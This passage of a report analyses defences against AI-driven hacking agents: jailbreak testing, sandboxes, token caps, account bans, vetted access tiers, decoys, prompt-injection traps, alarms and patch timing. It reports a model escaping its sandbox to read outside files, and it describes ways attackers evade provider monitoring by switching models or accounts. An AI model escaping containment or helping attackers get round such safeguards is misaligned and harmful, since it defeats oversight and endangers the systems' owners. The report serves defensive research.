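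In September, Anthropic revised the test and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Outside testers reached similar conclusions. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for public flaws, and never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions produced one, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical parts. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to two of 200 harmful or sensitive questions.

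These results measure how well the safeguards resist testers over hours or days. Criminals may have months, although they also risk losing their accounts.

### Withholding execution or network access

Some providers run code for their users on their own servers. A provider can switch this service off for suspicious requests, or for everyone. An ablation by He and colleagues suggests that an agent with no way to run code would be much weaker, but a provider can withhold only its own servers, and the agent may be able to run code elsewhere. Switching the service off for everyone would also take it away from people who use it for ordinary work, such as analysing a spreadsheet or testing a small program.

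A milder measure is to run the code in a sandbox with no internet connection. The agent then can't attack a live target from the provider's servers, but it can still debug an exploit on a copy of the target inside the sandbox. ExploitGym's agents wrote their exploits with restricted internet access, so isolation does more to prevent deployment than debugging. Legitimate users can no longer download software libraries, read current documentation or test a program that depends on an online service from the sandbox. The lack of internet access also caused problems in the joint testing exercise.

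A sandbox also has to keep the agent contained. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a sandbox and read files outside the sandbox, an incident Anthropic rates as low severity.

No experiment has measured how many attacks a provider would prevent by withholding hosted execution or cutting off its network access.

### Capping attempts and tokens

If each attempt at an exploit has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 27% (1 − 0.9³) with a cap of three attempts and 65% with a cap of ten. A strict cap therefore makes a large difference, as long as the attacker cannot make more attempts elsewhere.

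Now suppose that the attacker can start again elsewhere, with another provider whose model is equally good and has the same cap.

| Cap on attempts at each provider | One provider | Two providers | Four providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 47% | 72% |
| 10 | 65% | 88% | 99% |

An attacker has a better chance with four providers that each allow three attempts than with one that allows ten. The providers could keep the chance at 27% only by sharing information about users and allowing no more than three attempts in total.

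An attacker who reaches the cap may switch to a weaker model that has none. If each attempt with that model has a 2% chance of success, 50 attempts after the three capped ones raise the overall chance from 27% to 73%. If the weaker model can't do the task at all, the chance stays at 27%. Caps and blocks on the best models therefore matter most for attacks that no other available model can complete.

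A provider can't easily count attempts, because one agent run may contain dozens, but it can count tokens. In AISI's tests, no model completed the 32-step corporate network with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a lower cap would have prevented every completion. Newer models often need fewer tokens for the same work, so a cap that was strict last year may no longer stop anything.

Token caps also restrict some of a provider's best customers. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change across a program of 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A cap low enough to stop a long attack might stop that job too. Current usage limits ration capacity and don't prevent misuse, because subscribers can pay for more usage once they reach them. Anthropic states on its *Cyber Verification Program* page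 that Mythos and Fable models can together use up to half of a subscriber's weekly allowance on its Max and Ultra plans.

No experiment has tested a cap against an attacker who can continue with another account or model.

### Closing accounts and checking identities

A provider can close an account when it finds misuse, whether during an attack or afterwards. To find misuse that is visible only across several requests, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable, Mythos and similarly capable models for 30 days. Businesses that could previously avoid such storage lose some privacy, although Anthropic says it logs every time a person looks at the data and won't use it for training.

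The effect of a ban depends on how easily the user can return. Suppose again that each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and that each failure has a 20% chance of getting the account closed. By the formula for attacks on live targets, an attacker has a 36% chance of ever succeeding with one account, and a 73% chance with three accounts used one after another. Anthropic's review of 832 banned accounts shows that providers enforce their rules, but nobody has measured how many attacks the bans prevented or how many users came back. Anthropic detected the 2025 spying campaign, but a few intrusions still succeeded.

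Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get. They also let a provider block risky work for the public while permitting it for people who do it professionally. Since October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
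| Red Team | Penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | The same kind of work on critical infrastructure, and research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Applicants for the Red Team tier also need evidence such as professional certifications or past reports. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government. The program normally requires data retention, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees misuse. Every tier still forbids extortion and mass destruction of data.

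Approved users still run into some blocks on permitted work. Independent researchers can't get the two higher tiers, so those who develop exploits to report flaws may have to use a weaker model or join an organisation. Anthropic warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak Access (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), which has Blue and Red tiers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in defence. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it expects these measures, combined with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse but not to prevent all of it.

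Approved accounts have fewer restrictions, which makes them attractive to steal and is probably why both companies have tightened their login rules. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September 2026, individual members have needed a physical security device to keep their access. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace the keys their programs use at least every seven days, and from 15 December its Defense tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. No experiment has measured whether this kind of vetting reduces the number of attacks.

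### When the code runs on the user's own machine

The main objection to withholding tools is that users can run code themselves. A user can ask a model for a program, run it and send the error back as text. The model gets the same feedback, so withholding tools only makes the loop less convenient. Coding agents such as Claude Code can automate the copying and pasting. They normally run commands on the user's own computer, so they would still work if the provider closed its hosted sandboxes.

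The provider still sees the text. On each pass through the loop, the user has to send the error and ask for a repair, which gives the provider a chance to refuse, switch models or detect a pattern. The provider needs to examine the whole exchange, because it can learn much more about a program's purpose from five revisions of the same exploit, with reports of how the target responded to each, than from one error message.

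This approach covers only the part of the exchange that one provider sees. The exploit_agent system used several models, some run locally, so no company had a complete record. Keeping data for 30 days helps Anthropic link requests sent to its own models, but not requests sent to other models.

The loop is even harder to interrupt with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. When someone runs one privately, no provider can see the prompts, cap the tokens or close the account, and that person can also train the model not to refuse. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Blocking Fable 5 from these particular tasks therefore did not make them harder for an attacker.

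The gap between open-weight models and the best commercial models has been wide on more difficult tasks. On ExploitGym, the open-weight GLM-5.1 succeeded on four tasks, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview. Even if GLM-5.1 had succeeded on all 23 tasks it refused, it would have reached only 27. Safeguards on the best commercial models therefore restrict access to much greater ability than the open-weight model showed in that test, but only until an open-weight model catches up.

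### Friction, cost and detection

The reply to these objections is that a safeguard can be useful even if it can be bypassed. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model act as if it had no safeguards across a wide range of tasks. It aims to make any that remain slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. An outside bug bounty on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test.

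Even small obstacles probably stop some attackers. The criminals behind the zero-day exploit that Google found in May 2026 probably hadn't tested it properly. People who skip such an easy step may not spend days looking for a way past a classifier or setting up a private model. They also resemble the novice in the threat model more closely than a state-backed group does.

More capable attackers can spread the cost of a jailbreak over many victims. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, that time would cost $7,400. If an attacker did find a reusable jailbreak for the same money, it would cost far more for a single victim than the $200 needed to have a skilled person fix a broken draft. In a campaign like the one against PaperCut, with at least 440 compromised servers, it would cost about $17 per server.

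Larger campaigns are easier for the provider to detect because they send more requests. Attackers who know this may switch to models they run themselves, as Google suspects one China-linked group has done. They then lose the capabilities of the best commercial models and have to pay for hardware or steal it.

No experiment has measured how much providers' safeguards reduce the number of attacks people complete against real systems. The filter test on ExploitGym and Anthropic's automated attacker come closest, but both used practice targets and neither let the attacker switch to another provider's model. A better experiment would give teams of varying skill the same practice network, with safeguards on for some teams and off for others. The teams could use any other model, and the researchers would count completed attacks instead of blocked requests.

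## Interrupting the loop at the target

An attacking agent also gets feedback from the system it attacks. The system's owner can withhold, delay or falsify that feedback, even if the attacker runs a private model that no provider can monitor. Feedback helps an agent most when it is fast, specific, accurate and repeatable, and when failures have no consequences. Each defence at the target removes at least one of these conditions.

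### Less informative error messages

Vague error messages limit what an agent can learn from a failed request. If a website replies "request failed" instead of showing the database query that went wrong, the agent still learns that the request failed but not why.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from harmless tasks. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) had five OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, continue from 168 situations in which an agent's tool call had just failed, and varied the error message. When the fault lay in the call itself, such as a missing field, the models recovered about as often from a bare "Operation failed." as from a message that stated the cause. They could see their own call and find the mistake. Stating the cause helped more when the fault lay elsewhere. After a login had expired, the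 models recovered 82% of the time when the message stated the cause and 61% when it didn't.

Vague error messages should therefore do little to hinder an agent that has sent a badly formed request, and somewhat more when the problem depends on hidden facts about the server. They may have worked better in the past, since *HackWorld* (2025) found that agents at the time typically stalled on routine errors such as a missing page. Vague messages also make faults harder for honest customers and developers to fix.

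### Rate limits and lockouts

A rate limit slows feedback. At one attempt per minute, a thousand attempts take about 17 hours. That is a serious obstacle to a program that guesses passwords, but an agent chooses its attempts more carefully. Claude Mythos Preview's successful runs on ExploitGym averaged 225 model calls. If each call had sent one request to a server that delayed its replies by four seconds, a run of that length would have taken only 15 minutes longer.

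The wording of the refusal can matter too. When Xu and Wu's agents hit a rate limit and read "Wait before retrying.", they recovered only 6% of the time, because most stopped. With "Operation failed." they recovered 59% of the time, because many tried again and the second call worked. Hiding the reason helped these agents, but they had no clock or command line, and a hacking agent with those tools can wait before retrying.

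A lockout turns a resettable target into a non-resettable one by giving failures a consequence. It can also take effect very quickly. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set up a fake login service beside a small test application. When an attacker logged in to the fake service, the application began refusing that attacker's valid key within 303 milliseconds. Another client's 100 requests all succeeded.

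Lockouts work only if the defender can recognise the same attacker again. Ghifiardi's test clients couldn't disguise their identity, but a real attacker may be able to switch accounts or internet addresses. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, five agents attacked together and the system locked out only three. An attacker with many targets, like the one behind the PaperCut campaign, may also need only a few attempts at each.

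### Decoy systems and credentials

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate use, so anyone who attacks it is suspect. A canary credential is a fake password or key that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Both make the agent's feedback less accurate by signaling progress where there is none.

Ghifiardi found that an agent may ignore decoys if it has an easier route. In two sessions, a small local model never touched the decoys and took a real key from a debugging page that leaked it. Ghifiardi then tested another small model in 20 sessions under each of three conditions. The model stole the protected records in all 20 sessions when the page leaked the real key, and in none when Ghifiardi had closed the leak. Putting a canary key where the leak had been could not reduce thefts further, but it led to the attacker's detection and lockout in 19 of 20 sessions.

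In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested decoys on web applications whose flaws had not been fixed. Before the attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 read each application's source code, predicted where an attacker might strike, and planned fake pages and credentials. If a visitor touched a decoy or attacked one of the predicted places, a router sent that request and all the visitor's later ones to an isolated copy of the application. One of the attackers was ARTEX, the agent in the FBI's November alert.

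| Attacker | Applications | Compromised without decoys | Compromised with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 from CVE-Bench | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

Only 31 of ARTEX's runs against decoys on the first 40 applications were valid, but the invalid runs that finished didn't compromise the real application either. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in under half a minute.

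In 14 of the 40 applications and 12 of the 20, ARTEX's exploits still worked, but on the copy. The agent therefore got accurate feedback about its exploit but false feedback about what it had broken into. An attacker who noticed the switch could return under a new identity and use the finished exploit on the real application. The experiment didn't test this, because all the attacker's requests reached the router through one known channel. Roh and colleagues also didn't compare their system with simply blocking the visitors it identified, which would have given ARTEX nowhere to practise.

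Decoys can also catch legitimate users. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the canary key instead and lost its access. Defenders have long assumed that honest users never touch a decoy, but that assumption is weaker when some of those users are agents. Roh and colleagues' router never diverted a harmless automated visitor in 117 runs, though that visitor only followed links.

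### Responses designed to mislead language models

Other defences target the weaknesses of language models, again by making feedback less accurate. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, planted text in files, logs and web pages. Some of it hid valuable assets, some revealed that the intruder was a language model, and some led agents into endless loops. The method exploited models' limited memory and their tendency to accept whatever they read and follow one lead to its end. It protected all 11 test machines.

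Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, used prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads. Their system, Mantis, waits until an agent breaks into a decoy service, then adds the instructions to the service's reply. The instructions either trap the agent in pointless work or lead it to give the defender access to the attacker's computer. Mantis was more than 95% effective against models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

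Fixed tricks of this kind seem to have lost their effect. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 of them from the two earlier studies and planted them in 15 CVE-Bench applications. Four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had three tries at each application. They succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application, the same number as without the tricks. Eight of the tricks had no visible effect, and the other five made an agent waste one or two actions.

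This was not an exact repeat of Mantis, whose designers found agents easier to steer after breaking into a decoy. But Mantis's lead author, Pasquini, now agrees that models are harder to fool. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) note that developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions. This resistance is incomplete. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where injected instructions succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100.

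Newer defences adapt their deception to what the agent does. AgentSnare uses a small language model to invent files and services as the agent explores, and a separate program keeps them consistent with what the agent has already seen. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) describes a similar system, tested separately on eight hacking agents. In both tests, the agents could still reach the real target.

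| Defence | Real target exploited without it | Real target exploited with it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fixed tricks | 29 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Decoy with scripted replies (Cowrie) | 29 of 60 | 19 of 60 |
| Decoy with model-written replies (HoneyLLMd) | 29 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| AgentTrap | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |

The difficulty of the targets may explain why the two adaptive systems had such different results. The agents tested against AgentTrap attacked a single flaw that they almost always exploited when nothing distracted them. AgentSnare's targets were harder, and its decoys took up about half of the agents' tool calls, which were limited to 200 per run. An agent with a higher limit might have finished the real attack anyway. The choice of model also mattered, since several agents running Claude recognised AgentTrap's fake page as an attempt to steal their credentials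 and refused to cooperate.

Attackers can also prepare their agents for decoys. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, found that agents given ordinary instructions correctly identified 19% of honeypots, compared with 97% when the prompt explained the telltale signs. Researchers had already published the signs of these well-known honeypots. AgentSnare creates new decoys for each attack, and when its designers tested it against Rouxii running GPT-5.4, Rouxii exploited none of the applications. But Rouxii had exploited only three of the 15 applications when they had no defence, so the test is weak evidence of how AgentSnare would perform against stronger attackers.

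Pasquini and Reworr's team uses traps for the more modest purpose of identifying the attacking model. Their fake services require ordinary information, such as a written record of a change, before handing over what the agent is trying to get. The defender can use the agent's replies to tell which of 15 models is attacking, with about 90% accuracy. This doesn't stop the attack, but the defender could then alert the model's provider, if it has one.

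### Alarms triggered by repeated failures

An alarm also gives failures a consequence, because the defender learns something from every mistake. Agents that retry often should be easy to notice. According to Otto, the noisy traces Google sees from autonomous attack tools appear even when an attack succeeds.

Whether defenders notice an agent's attack depends on their detection tools. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks of attacks on a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, which had the same defences as the real one. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a chain of five steps that led to other users' data, for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. More advanced monitoring flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected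 traffic. AISI doesn't report whether these alerts came early enough to stop the attack.

The threshold for an alarm is hard to set. Roh and colleagues' router treated a burst of requests for missing pages as suspicious, but the basic version diverted a visitor only after a further sign. In one run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a path that didn't exist before it opened a decoy, which exposed it. A stricter version diverted any suspicious visitor at its 20th request, and in nine of 39 runs this rule caught ARTEX before any other did. But the harmless automated visitor also looked suspicious in two runs, on an application with broken links. A low threshold could therefore shut out honest users of a badly maintained site.

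### Rehearsal on a private copy

All of these defences depend on the attacker having to learn from the real system. If the software is free or on sale, an attacker can install a copy and practise on it in private. The attacker in the PaperCut campaign did this, and *Automation-Exploit* (Andreucci and Castiglione, 2026) describes a research system that debugs on a replica before making a single attempt on the real target. A private copy also gives better feedback than any server would. In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025), when the model's attempt failed, the test software reported which part of the application the attempt had not reached.

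Rehearsal makes lockouts and alarms much less useful. In the earlier example of a live target that can lock the attacker out, a 10% chance per attempt gave a 36% chance of ever succeeding. If rehearsal raises the chance per attempt to 90%, the attacker succeeds 98% of the time. Rehearsal also leaves fewer failed attempts for an alarm to count. Without lockouts, an attacker with a 10% chance per attempt fails nine times on average before succeeding. At 90%, the attacker averages about one failure in every nine attacks.

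Decoys offer some protection even against a single attempt. Roh and colleagues' router can divert the first malicious request it receives if the defender predicted where that request would go. But the plans named the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 cases. In the other 17, the router caught ARTEX because the agent probed elsewhere first, which a well-rehearsed attacker wouldn't need to do.

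An attacker's private copy may still differ from the target because the attacker may not know the owner's settings, custom code or network. The n8n exploit in Unit 42's record failed for this kind of reason. Attackers can't install a copy at all if the software runs only on its owner's servers.

### Faster patching

Once the owner has installed a patch that removes the flaw, rehearsing an exploit for that flaw gains the attacker nothing. But publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, as the exploit_agent system demonstrated, which puts everyone who hasn't installed it at greater risk. In the PaperCut case, owners had four days to install the emergency patches before the campaign with hundreds of agents began. Installing patches quickly can't help against zero-days, because attackers exploit them before a patch exists.

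Rushing a patch is also risky, because an untested one can break a working system or leave part of the flaw in place. Mierczuk and colleagues' study of six flaws suggests the risk is higher when a model writes the patch without close supervision.

Agents can change whether a server's owner should test a patch before installing it. Suppose that an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing a serious outage, and that two days of testing would cut this to 0.2%. If attackers have a 0.1% chance per day of breaking into an unpatched server, waiting two days adds about 0.2 percentage points of break-in risk and removes 0.8 points of outage risk. Waiting is then the better choice if a break-in and an outage would do equal harm. If agents raise the daily chance of a break-in to 2%, the same wait adds about 4 points, and the owner should patch at once.

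These numbers are illustrative, and an owner can take a course between the two extremes. Installing the patch on a few servers first limits the damage if the patch is faulty, and switching off the vulnerable feature can protect the other servers in the meantime. Owners can also use a staging copy to find flaws before attackers do. AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens for its whole exercise, though its most experienced engineers had to spend time separating the serious findings from the false ones.
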